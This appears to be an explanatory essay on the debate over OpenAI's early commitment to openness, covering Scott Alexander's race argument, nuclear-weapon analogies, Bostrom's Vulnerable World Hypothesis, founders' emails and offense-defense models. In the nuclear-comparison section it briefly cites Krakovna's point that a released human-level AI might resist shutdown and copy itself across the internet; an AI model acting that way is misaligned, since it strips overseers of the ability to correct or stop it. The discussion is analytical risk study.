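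Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI rebels and no politician plans a coup.

Kulveit and Davidson both expect ordinary people to lose power because the powerful will no longer need them, though only Davidson's scenario involves someone who sets out to exploit this. Giving each person an AI might not restore their influence in either case. A government or company that can run as many AIs as it can afford has little need for a citizen's AI. Citizens who can't threaten to withhold their work would have to rely on elections, courts or owning machines.

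## Why did critics compare it to giving away nuclear weapons?

Musk himself had compared AI to nuclear weapons, in a tweet that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Thornhill 2016, *Artificial intelligence*). On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander cited the remark against him on Slate Star Codex. Alexander agreed about the danger and concluded that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

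An investor in AI startups made a similar objection on his blog that month. He asked whether people would be safe if a few bad guys had nuclear bombs and more good guys had them too.

### The Model T bomb

Alexander began with a parable set in 1920, in which a group of rich and educated people worry that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They pay for their own research and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is rare enough for one country to monopolize. So they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the engine parts of a Model T Ford. If the builder makes any mistake, the bomb explodes during assembly and destroys half the planet. The group sends instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both halves of the planet have been destroyed.

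In the story, the inventors completely solve the problem of monopoly, but the world still ends, without anyone attacking anyone else, because some householders build their bombs badly.

Alexander then described AI development as a race between two characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests makes him faster, so he wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage.

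Publishing would ruin this plan. Suppose Dr. Good is three years ahead of Dr. Amoral in learning how to build a superintelligence, and then needs two years to test it. If he keeps his work secret, he finishes testing a year before Dr. Amoral learns how to build one. If he publishes, Dr. Amoral can switch on his own copy at once, while Dr. Good still has two years of testing to do. Researchers have built formal models of such races, but the basic point holds without them, as long as Dr. Good is in the lead. A careful laboratory that is behind has no lead to lose, although publishing may still speed up its rivals.

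This objection differs from the familiar one that bad people will misuse AI, which Bostrom raised with Thornhill. Bostrom said he knew of nobody who wanted to open-source the software for lethal autonomous weapons, and he asked whether it was good to give despots better tools to protect themselves against a rebellion. Dr. Amoral doesn't plan to misuse AI, and he might run a respected company and sincerely want to cure cancer.

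Altman's answer to Levy addressed only deliberate misuse. If most people are good, they may well band together against someone malicious, but good people can be careless, and others may see no reason to stop them until it is too late.

Alexander's argument also depends on nobody having time to correct a mistake, which is why he spent much of the essay on hard takeoff. Besides arguing from evolution, he guessed that human intelligence might be limited by things like the width of the birth canal, which don't affect computers. If so, researchers who understood enough to build a cow-level mind might reach the human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by increasing the number tenfold again.

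Size turned out to matter a great deal. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had more than 100 times as many adjustable parameters as GPT-2 and was much more capable. But it was far from superintelligent, and each further tenfold increase in size has taken time and a lot of money, which gives other people some chance to react.

A hard takeoff would make the control problem worse too. Researchers could test a cow-level AI thoroughly and still not know how it would behave once it became smarter than they were, because a superhuman mind has many more ways to cause trouble. Alexander thought a lot of careful work on the cow-level AI might prevent this, but nobody could count on having time for it if the program were public.

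He summed up openness as a trade-off. If AI progresses slowly and is easy to control, openness prevents anyone from gaining too much power as its only owner, but if AI progresses quickly and is hard to control, openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. Sutskever accepted much of this when he answered the essay in his January 2016 email to Musk.

Alexander also briefly considered a mixed case, in which AI becomes powerful very quickly but stays obedient. He said Dr. Evil really would be a threat then, and nobody should give him the research. He said much less about the opposite case, in which AI progresses slowly but is hard to control. Openness would help more there because outsiders could study failures while they were still small, though outsiders would also cause some of them.

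### What were the founders afraid of?

Alexander complained that he couldn't tell what future OpenAI was trying to prevent. One possibility was that a single company would dominate AI, as Microsoft once dominated personal computers, but he pointed out that Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft, Linux was free, and people pirated every new version of Windows. Another was that AI would make the rich richer, but he noted that software costs almost nothing to copy and that companies already competed to give complicated programs away. Even if rich people got premium versions, he thought that would be far less serious than the destruction of the human race.

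Google might also secretly build an AI more powerful than the American government and take over the world. Alexander found this "sort of scary" and would have preferred constitutional government. But he wasn't sure that Larry Page would be a worse ruler than the available politicians if he had a superintelligence to help him and there was plenty for everyone.

Some of these answers are weaker than they look. Microsoft lost its dominance partly because of Google, the company the founders now feared, so the example shows only that one giant can replace another. The point about piracy also weakens Alexander's argument. If people always manage to copy valuable software, somebody will eventually copy Dr. Good's AI too, and secrecy will only delay Dr. Amoral, though a delay might be enough because Dr. Good needs time.

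Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad a permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction. If it would be a tenth as bad, openness has to prevent more than ten tyrannies for every extinction it causes. If it would be nearly as bad, openness has to prevent only slightly more than one. Alexander made tyranny sound mild by imagining Larry Page as the tyrant. It sounds much worse if the tyrant is a head of state who already has an army and a secret police.

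For the less extreme cases, Alexander relied on the government to step in. The United States has restrained very large companies, but doing so has usually taken years. It sued AT&T in 1974 and broke up the company's telephone monopoly in 1984. It sued Microsoft in 1998, persuaded a judge to order a breakup in 2000, lost that order on appeal in 2001 and then settled. It sued Google over its search business in 2020. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but in 2025 he declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser.

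Officials may also be unwilling to act. Hibbard replied to Alexander in March 2016 that AI's complexity made it an ideal candidate for regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. He thought that only an informed public could prevent this and that people would need to know what companies were using AI for.

These delays don't refute Alexander's argument, which relied on governments to restrain companies only if AI progressed slowly. But he also thought openness was safest in that case, so he didn't give much reason to rely on governments alone.

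### How are AI and nuclear weapons different?

Alexander had to imagine a bomb that needs no uranium because a real nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are harder to produce than the design. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee he knew of an extremely simple bomb that needed about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide powder, some high explosives and a few things from a hardware store.

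Although spies and scientists spread the secrets of nuclear weapons decades ago, only nine states have them, in large part because the material needed to build them is scarce. An AI program is information, so anyone can copy it for almost nothing. In this respect it resembles Alexander's imaginary bomb more than a real one. But running the program may still take a lot of hardware, and even in Alexander's story Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer.

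A bomb also has very few uses, whereas AI might help with nearly everything people do. This is the biggest problem with the comparison, because keeping AI from the public would mean giving up much more than keeping bombs from it. Bostrom himself told Thornhill that general AI, if it went well, would be "like Christmas 365 days a year". But a useful technology can still be unsafe, and its usefulness makes people more eager to run it before anyone has finished testing it.

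The long peace among nuclear states is weak evidence for Altman's plan. Those states deter one another by threatening retaliation, which can't deter Dr. Amoral, who doesn't expect anything to go wrong, and might not deter a rogue AI, which has no cities to lose. Altman was also counting on good AIs to stop the bad one, and no nuclear weapon has ever stopped another in that way.

A nuclear program is also easier to detect than a dangerous AI. Seismometers pick up underground tests, and inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant has enriched, but they can learn little about an AI from the data center that runs it.

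Finally, governments can dismantle bombs, as South Africa did around 1990 with the six it had built, but nobody can collect every copy of a published program. Bombs also can't copy themselves, whereas Krakovna pointed out that a released human-level AI might be hard to shut down or to stop from copying itself across the internet.

Alexander also pointed out that the United States was once the only country with the bomb and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage. The Russians stole the plans, several other countries got the bomb, and things turned out "pretty okay". He concluded that a brief monopoly is much less dangerous than handing out unstable super-bombs to avoid one. This is a reasonable point, but the American monopoly lasted only four years, and in 1947 the country had only about a dozen bombs. A company with the only superintelligence might have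 a far larger advantage and might not lose it.

### The replies from Hibbard and Krakovna

Hibbard rejected Alexander's assumption about speed. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. The institution that built it first would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so there would be little room for a sudden further gain. An AI would also need knowledge, which it could acquire only as fast as it could interact with the world.

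He also answered Alexander's point about the extra zero. Mammals with larger brains have more connections per neuron, so if AI works similarly, adding neurons should get harder as the system grows.

Hibbard was right that the most capable AI would require enormous computing power, but his claim about efficiency has held up less well. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Although that is not an explosion, a program that only a giant company can run today may be within reach of many more people in a few years.

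If Hibbard was right about hardware, Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral would find it hard to hide, because they would need huge computers and their AIs would have to deal with the outside world. He expected the public to turn against secret AI and press governments to find and stop them. He also thought AI would be good at detecting other AIs. He didn't explain how officials would tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one that used as many computers. His reply also applies better to a hidden project than to a careless one, since Dr. Amoral might work openly.

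Hibbard expected a few large AIs to dominate because the first successful ones would make money, which would pay for more intelligence and so bring in more money. He wanted openness so that the public could monitor them.

Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good, which is probably his best point. Alexander's argument assumes that the careful team really is careful and will stay that way. Hibbard cited Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that cheated on emissions tests, as an example of what secrecy can hide. The case supports outside scrutiny, but it isn't clearly an argument for publishing code, because researchers uncovered the cheating by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, without seeing the software.

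Krakovna tried to combine the two positions with her plan to publish an AI's goals but not the code for achieving them. In August 2016 she wrote that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed "really bad". She didn't think laboratories could realistically withhold everything, because researchers want recognition and others need to reproduce their results. Since outsiders can't easily check what a company is holding back, she suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

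Alexander might have accepted much of this. He ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results "not to share too quickly". The difficulty is that the goals of modern AI systems emerge from training on huge amounts of text and human feedback, not from a separate piece of code that the public could read. A company can publish a description of how it wants its AI to behave, but that doesn't show that the AI behaves that way.

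### Scholars who welcomed the spread of the bomb

Critics used nuclear weapons as an example of something nobody would want to spread. But some political scientists did want more countries to have them, for reasons similar to the founders' reasons for wanting AI widely distributed.

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the bomb makes states exceedingly cautious because they might lose everything in a war. A country doesn't need a large arsenal. If it deployed ten real warheads and ten dummies, no enemy could be sure of destroying them all in a first strike. Waltz thought even erratic rulers could be deterred. Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, stopped provoking Britain as soon as it seemed British troops might come. Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or rapid spread.

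Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker went further, arguing that the chance of a conflict between two countries going nuclear falls to zero when every country has the bomb. Scott Sagan quotes them in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Waltz, first published in 1995.

Sagan thought Waltz was wrong to treat states like careful individuals. Armies control most weapons, and like other large organizations they follow routines, lose sight of their overall goals and protect their own interests. Military officers may also favor attacking a rival before it can build a bomb, and if generals run the government, there may be nobody to overrule them. Sagan compared the Cold War to walking across thin ice, and thought that the superpowers having done it once was no reason to expect others to manage it, or to keep taking the risk.

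India and Pakistan provide some evidence for each side. They fought a small war in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged air and missile strikes in 2025. The bomb hasn't stopped them from fighting, but neither conflict became a full-scale war.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of owners. If each owner has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined annual chance is about 0.9 percent with nine owners, 63 percent with 1,000, and nearly 100 percent with a million.

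Waltz's argument therefore supports the founders less than it might seem to. He wrote about a handful of governments, each with a territory to lose. He also thought that building a bomb took trained scientists and years of steady effort, so the most unstable governments were the least likely to try. Freely available AI would remove that barrier because people could use it without having to build it.

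Unlike the founders, Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several, because each knows exactly whom to watch. He also argued that nuclear forces "do not add up", so weaker states can't match a superpower by pooling their weapons. Altman was counting on many weaker AIs to match a stronger one in roughly that way.

### "Easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom developed a thought experiment much like Alexander's parable, but about technology in general. He asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

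Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government shut down physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Police could confiscate glass and batteries but would never find them all. Many cities would be destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, civilization survives without glass or electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials.

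In Alexander's story, the world would have been fine if the inventors had kept quiet, but in Bostrom's, secrecy fails too because someone else will make the same discovery. If AI is like the discovery in Bostrom's story, closing OpenAI's research would delay the problem but not solve it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output for over a decade. The world would have to leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

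- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. So even if most humans are good, as Altman told Levy, that may not be enough to make widely distributed AI safe.

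Making people better might not help much either. Bostrom estimated that halving the residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization. Halving the residual changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the residual's new size and its old one. If that number could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance of this is about 6 percent.

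Bostrom also considered accidents, which are closer to what worried Alexander. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. In 1942 other scientists had calculated that an atomic explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire, and luckily they were right.

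Bostrom asked what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared that Hitler would. Here Dr. Good behaves like Dr. Amoral because he is afraid of losing to someone worse. Alexander suspected that something similar explained OpenAI, which he thought looked like "an act of desperation" in an intensifying race.

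Bostrom's general remedy for technologies that make destruction easy was to watch everybody. He described a system in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and an AI would monitor the recordings and alert the police to suspicious behavior. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output. He said he was leaving out the objections because people knew them well. An obvious one for OpenAI's founders would have been that whoever ran the system would have the kind of power they wanted to keep from Google. If the hypothesis is true, distributing dangerous technology would be disastrous, but preventing the disaster might require an enormous concentration of power.

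Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2018 reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had never seen anyone present a data series showing that small groups could do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. These objections are a good reason not to make everyone wear a surveillance camera yet. They are less reassuring about sudden discoveries, because nobody could have predicted the power of the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of bomb sizes up to 1944.

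Nielsen's alternative, which he called the Friendly World Hypothesis, was that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to find a technology that makes ruin nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He had implicitly believed this for most of his life, but he took Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that scientists should always explore as freely as they do today.

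Nielsen argued that a scientist who understands the chemistry can look for dangerous reactions in the right place, whereas nature searches at random. He was replying to the view, which some people find comforting, that nature has run countless chemical experiments over billions of years without destroying the planet. He imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, any of them could burn the whole surface.

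He also came to think that the laws of physics alone don't determine whether such recipes for ruin exist. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, so the same recipe might be ruinous in one world and fairly harmless in another.

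## Did the founders intend to release everything?

The founders did not intend to release everything, and Altman had told Musk so before the laboratory had a name. Some of the founders also admitted it in public within weeks of the launch, though less plainly than in private. Meanwhile, Altman and Musk kept making statements about openness that sounded unconditional.

### Before the launch

Altman emailed Musk a governance plan on 24 June 2015, in which he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". He didn't explain how they would decide. Hard cases would presumably have gone to the five trustees he also proposed.

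Altman became more specific on 20 November, when he proposed a board consisting of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. The bylaws would bar anyone from releasing technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" without the board's consent, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The board would have had a lot of discretion, because the wording could be read to cover any powerful AI or almost nothing that a laboratory could build in 2015. Musk objected to other parts of the plan but not to this rule.

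The rule is missing from the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 and later filed with the state of California as an attachment to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). It may have survived in the employment contracts. The bylaws put the board in charge of everything the company did, so the directors could still have blocked a release, but the bylaws didn't require researchers to ask first. They also let the directors choose their own successors and reserved no seats for outsiders. The registration form lists Musk and Altman as directors but not Sutskever, the only AI researcher on the board that Altman had proposed.

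OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation on 8 December, three days before the launch. The certificate made only a weak commitment to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In their drafts of the announcement from that morning, Musk and Altman both had OpenAI itself distributing AI technology as broadly as possible. The published version called for broad distribution but did not promise that OpenAI would do it, and said only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish. The emails do not show that anyone made the change to weaken the promise.

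Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. That is hard to reconcile with the rule he had proposed three weeks earlier. He may have been thinking of the papers and small programs that OpenAI would produce in its first few years, which were unlikely to endanger humanity. But Levy also asked about Dr. Evil in that interview, so readers would naturally have assumed that the promise covered dangerous AI too.

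### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted emailed Musk about interviews in which he and his colleagues had praised open-source AI. The writer warned that open-source AI was no "panacea" and might make the world less safe, linked to Alexander's essay, and asked for counterarguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

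Sutskever briefly restated Alexander's warning about a hard takeoff and accepted it. "As we get closer to building AI," he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. The published emails include no reply from Altman or Brockman.

Alexander had granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly, but Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open however fast AI improved. That may be a sensible precaution, since people might not recognize a hard takeoff until it was too late. But it meant OpenAI would also share less in a slow takeoff, where the founders' argument for distribution was strongest.

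Sutskever reconciled this with the company's name by saying that "open" referred to the benefits of AI, not the science behind it. He added that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" "for recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly medium term.

Other emails connect openness with hiring. In November, Brockman had told Musk that the announcement should above all appeal to the research community, or at least to the people they wanted to hire. OpenAI paid less than its rivals, and the freedom to publish was one of the few things it could offer instead. The founders may still have believed their public argument, since a policy can help both safety and recruitment, but Sutskever mentioned no safety benefit from sharing the science. A laboratory that publishes to attract staff has less reason to continue once it is famous or can pay more.

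Sutskever probably didn't expect OpenAI to become less open soon. In a podcast that month, he said that full human-level AI might be decades away (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Sutskever on Talking Machines*). By July 2017 he was much more optimistic, and told Musk that OpenAI might have enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years, although finding the right algorithm would take another two to four. So the time for being less open had moved from possibly decades away to perhaps six to eight years away.

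### What the public heard in 2016

Later in January, OpenAI's researchers answered questions on Reddit, and Futurism reprinted some of the answers. Sutskever explained the "open" in OpenAI in nearly the same words as in his email to Musk. He said that if the company discovered something that made it easy to build malicious AI, it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". OpenAI was starting an ethics committee, whose only members so far were Musk and Altman.

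Another questioner asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman replied that its only fixed goal was to benefit humanity and that everything else was a tactic. He said safety would take priority in "an irreconcilable conflict", and promised that OpenAI would be transparent about any change of approach unless transparency seemed unsafe.

Readers of these answers could have learned that OpenAI might not release everything, but the answers were milder than what Sutskever had told Musk. They suggested only that OpenAI might have to be careful with some particular discovery. Sutskever had told Musk privately that he expected OpenAI to become less open in general. He also didn't tell Reddit users, as he had told Musk, that it was "totally OK" not to share the science, or that recruitment was a reason for sharing so much.

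Brockman was about as frank in March, when Wired's fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft reply included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits in all cases. Because he was writing for a magazine, the draft is poor evidence that the founders were hiding their doubts.

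It is better evidence that the founders hadn't fully worked out their position. Brockman's next answer assumed that many agents would have about the same capabilities, but they wouldn't if OpenAI withheld its most dangerous technology. A short delay for testing might do little harm to the balance between agents if AI was improving slowly, but Brockman didn't say how long the delay would be.

Musk continued to talk about distributing power after agreeing that it was fine not to share the science. Less than four months later, in April 2016, an aide forwarded him a journalist's request for comment, and he replied that the wise course was to make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He said this was why the founders had created OpenAI. He didn't explain how power would be widely distributed if only OpenAI understood the technology.

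OpenAI made an even stronger statement when it applied for tax exemption that September. According to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis" and that regularly sharing that research was "central to the mission". The passages the article quotes contain no exception for dangerous technology.

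Lawyers may have largely shaped this wording. Under American tax rules, making results available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis" is one way scientific research can qualify as charitable. OpenAI also promised to release results "regularly", which isn't a promise to release all of them. But an official who read the application would have had little reason to expect OpenAI to become less open as its research succeeded.

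Tad Friend's profile *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, published in The New Yorker in October 2016, describes Altman discussing this with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. Amodei told him that many people in the field thought OpenAI's goal was to build a friendly AI and then release its source code. Altman said OpenAI didn't plan to release all of its source code, but he asked his colleagues not to try to correct that impression, because doing so usually made things worse.

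### From sharing AI to sharing its benefits

By mid-2017 the founders were discussing a future in which OpenAI would keep important things to itself. In July, Sutskever wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips designed by the startup Cerebras. Nine days later Musk sent him and Brockman an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed completely. He thought OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project, though he didn't know when.

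A secret government project would be nearly the opposite of AI in everyone's hands. Yet in the registration form it filed the next month, OpenAI still said it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". The text was probably left over from earlier paperwork, because the mission statement in OpenAI's 2016 tax return was almost identical. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the returns year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that OpenAI dropped this passage in 2018.

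OpenAI was more candid on its website's mission page in 2017. In 2015 it had wanted AI itself to be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible, but now it wanted this for "AGI's benefits". It promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but expected in the long term to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". OpenAI had now publicly stated a plan much like Altman's unadopted rule of November 2015.

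OpenAI went further in its Charter, a short statement of principles. Jack Clark (2018), who worked for the company, told a congressional committee on 18 April 2018 that it had recently published the Charter. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research, but that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Sutskever had told Musk something similar two years earlier, but as a possibility rather than an expectation.

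The 2018 Charter has a section on "broadly distributed benefits", but nothing in it suggests that many AIs would keep one another in check. OpenAI still worried about concentrated power, and promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate" it. But other people now had to trust OpenAI to use its influence well, instead of having AI of their own as was intended in 2015. OpenAI also promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it, which would leave fewer independent developers close to AGI.

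Whether shared benefits can protect people depends on what they receive and whom they need protection from:

| What people receive | Protection from an outside attacker | Protection from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only if someone is selling protection | Very little |
| Protective products, such as vaccines | Good against the attacks they are designed for | Very little |
| Use of an AI on the developer's computers | Good while the developer allows it | None once the developer cuts them off |
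| A copy of the AI to run themselves | Uncertain, because the attacker has a copy too | Some, if the copy is nearly as good as the developer's own AI |

Sharing the benefits of AI might therefore work fairly well against Dr. Evil. If a laboratory used its AI to design a vaccine and gave the vaccine to everyone, people would be safer from an engineered virus without having any AI themselves, and Dr. Evil wouldn't get the AI either. For some threats this is better than Altman's original plan, but it leaves the laboratory itself unchecked.

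People could also share control of an AI without each having a copy, for example by voting on how its developer used it. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. The Charter contains no such plan, so the public would have had no formal way to stop OpenAI if it broke its promises.

Sutskever's timetable creates another problem for the distributed-AI argument. In 2016 AI was too weak for anyone to dominate the world with it, so sharing it did little to protect anybody. Sharing would matter most when AI was powerful, which was when he expected OpenAI to share less. Researchers elsewhere might still have learned enough from the early papers to put several laboratories near the front of the field by the time OpenAI stopped publishing. But that would create a handful of strong competitors rather than give everyone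 AI.

### Did they mislead the public?

OpenAI's openness can be read as provisional from the start, and there is strong evidence for this reading. Altman wanted limits in June and November 2015, and Sutskever and Brockman described limits publicly in January 2016. Their consistent reason was that some technology might be too dangerous to share. OpenAI had promised to encourage its researchers to publish, and it didn't clearly break that promise in 2018, when it published most of its work but expected to publish less in the future.

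The other reading is that the founders told the public something stronger than they believed. This is also largely true, but more so of Altman and Musk than of Sutskever and Brockman. Altman made an unqualified promise to Levy, and later preferred not to correct a misunderstanding even though he knew people in the field shared it. The person who wrote to Musk in January 2016 had got much the same impression from the interviews.

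This doesn't show that the founders planned to deceive anyone. They discussed their intentions on Reddit and in front of a reporter from The New Yorker, which people who want to hide their intentions don't usually do. They mostly put the attractive part of their position in the headlines and the qualifications where fewer people would look. This helped them recruit, and it may also have helped with donors and the tax authorities.

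OpenAI first made Sutskever's email public in March 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog on 6 March. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had agreed to make the company less open, and his reply, "Yup", is good evidence that he had. The exchange is weaker evidence that OpenAI had been candid with everyone else. A researcher who took a pay cut in 2016 to work in the open would have wanted to know that the research director expected the openness to end.

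## What did the argument assume about offense and defense?

Altman's comparison between people who misuse AI and ordinary criminals works only if stopping an attack isn't much harder than launching one. The founders said very little about this in 2015 and 2016.

### What had to be true

For many AIs to keep a bad one in check, at least five things have to be true:

- Most people who have AI mean well.
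- Their AIs do what they ask.
- Somebody notices an attack early enough to respond.
- Enough of the defenders act together.
- Attacking isn't much cheaper than defending.

The founders said that most people are good and would act together, and that AI should follow its user's will. They didn't explain how anyone would notice an attack in time, or why defenders would have the resources to stop it.

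The amount of resources that defense requires probably matters most, because a defense that needs few resources can make up for failures elsewhere. Encryption, for example, protects people who have no warning of an attack, even if most of their neighbors are malicious. If defense requires a great many resources, the defenders need nearly everything else to go right.

### The offense-defense balance

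Scholars of war call this the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with preventing or repairing the damage. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978 to explain why states that only want to be safe so often frighten one another into arming. He argued that much depends on whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. All the states can be fairly safe at once if it takes less than a dollar, but if it takes more, a state may decide that its best protection is to attack first.

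*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) measures the balance by dividing what an attacker must spend to take territory by what the defender has spent to hold it. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, defense has a threefold advantage.

Jervis also asked whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that builds a fortress protects itself without threatening its neighbors, because a fortress can't be used to invade. A laboratory that gives everyone a general-purpose AI can't offer the same reassurance, because people who want to attack get it too.

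Leaders have badly misjudged the balance between offense and defense before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that scholars often say European leaders failed to foresee the grueling warfare of the First World War because they hadn't recognized that machine guns and barbed wire had made it much harder to take territory.

A stronger offense may not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which a moderate offensive advantage is worse than a large one. With a moderate advantage, states have to spend heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. Wars are more likely when the advantage is large, but they are shorter and cheaper. The model gives little reason for reassurance about a weapon that could kill millions of people in a single attack.

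Some researchers doubt that it is worth asking whether offense or defense has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including how tempting it is to attack and how much damage attacks do. The paper treats the goal as shifting the balance toward defense, wherever it is now. That is sensible advice for someone choosing which security tools to build, but anyone deciding whether to give powerful AI to everybody needs at least a rough idea of which side has the advantage.

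### Two toy cases

The following two cases use invented numbers to illustrate how a large majority of good people can be decisive in one kind of conflict and nearly useless in another.

Suppose 100 people each have an AI with one unit of strength. Five of the people are malicious and 95 are good, but only half of the good ones coordinate, which gives them 47.5 units. One malicious person attacks. If attacking is 10 times as effective as defending, his AI counts for 10 units and he loses badly. If attacking is 100 times as effective, his AI counts for 100 units, and he would win even if all 95 good people joined the defense.

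The outcome also depends on how many people on each side act together. If only a tenth of the good people responded, they would have 9.5 units, and even the attacker with a tenfold advantage would narrowly win. He would also narrowly beat the original 47.5 units if the other four malicious people joined him.

Altman seems to have imagined something like this contest, in which the majority's strength adds up. In such a contest, giving AI to more people makes everyone safer from a lone attacker. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the coordinated defenders would have 4,750 units, and an attacker with a hundredfold advantage would lose.

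Suppose a single successful attack is catastrophic, and defenders stop each attack with a probability of 0.99. If five people attack once each, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all the attacks fail is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent. If 500 people attack once each, the chance falls to 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, even though the defenders are just as good at stopping each attack.

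As more people get a dangerous technology, the number of attackers grows even if the share who are malicious stays the same. If that share is 5 percent, there are 5 attackers when 100 people have the technology and 500 when 10,000 do. Wider access protects people when the stronger side wins, but it is disastrous when one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Good people's AIs could still help by making each defense more reliable. To restore a 95 percent chance that all 500 attackers fail, the defenders would have to let through only about one attack in 10,000 instead of one in 100. So if wide access multiplies the number of attackers by 100, it must also make defenses fail about 100 times less often to keep the risk the same.

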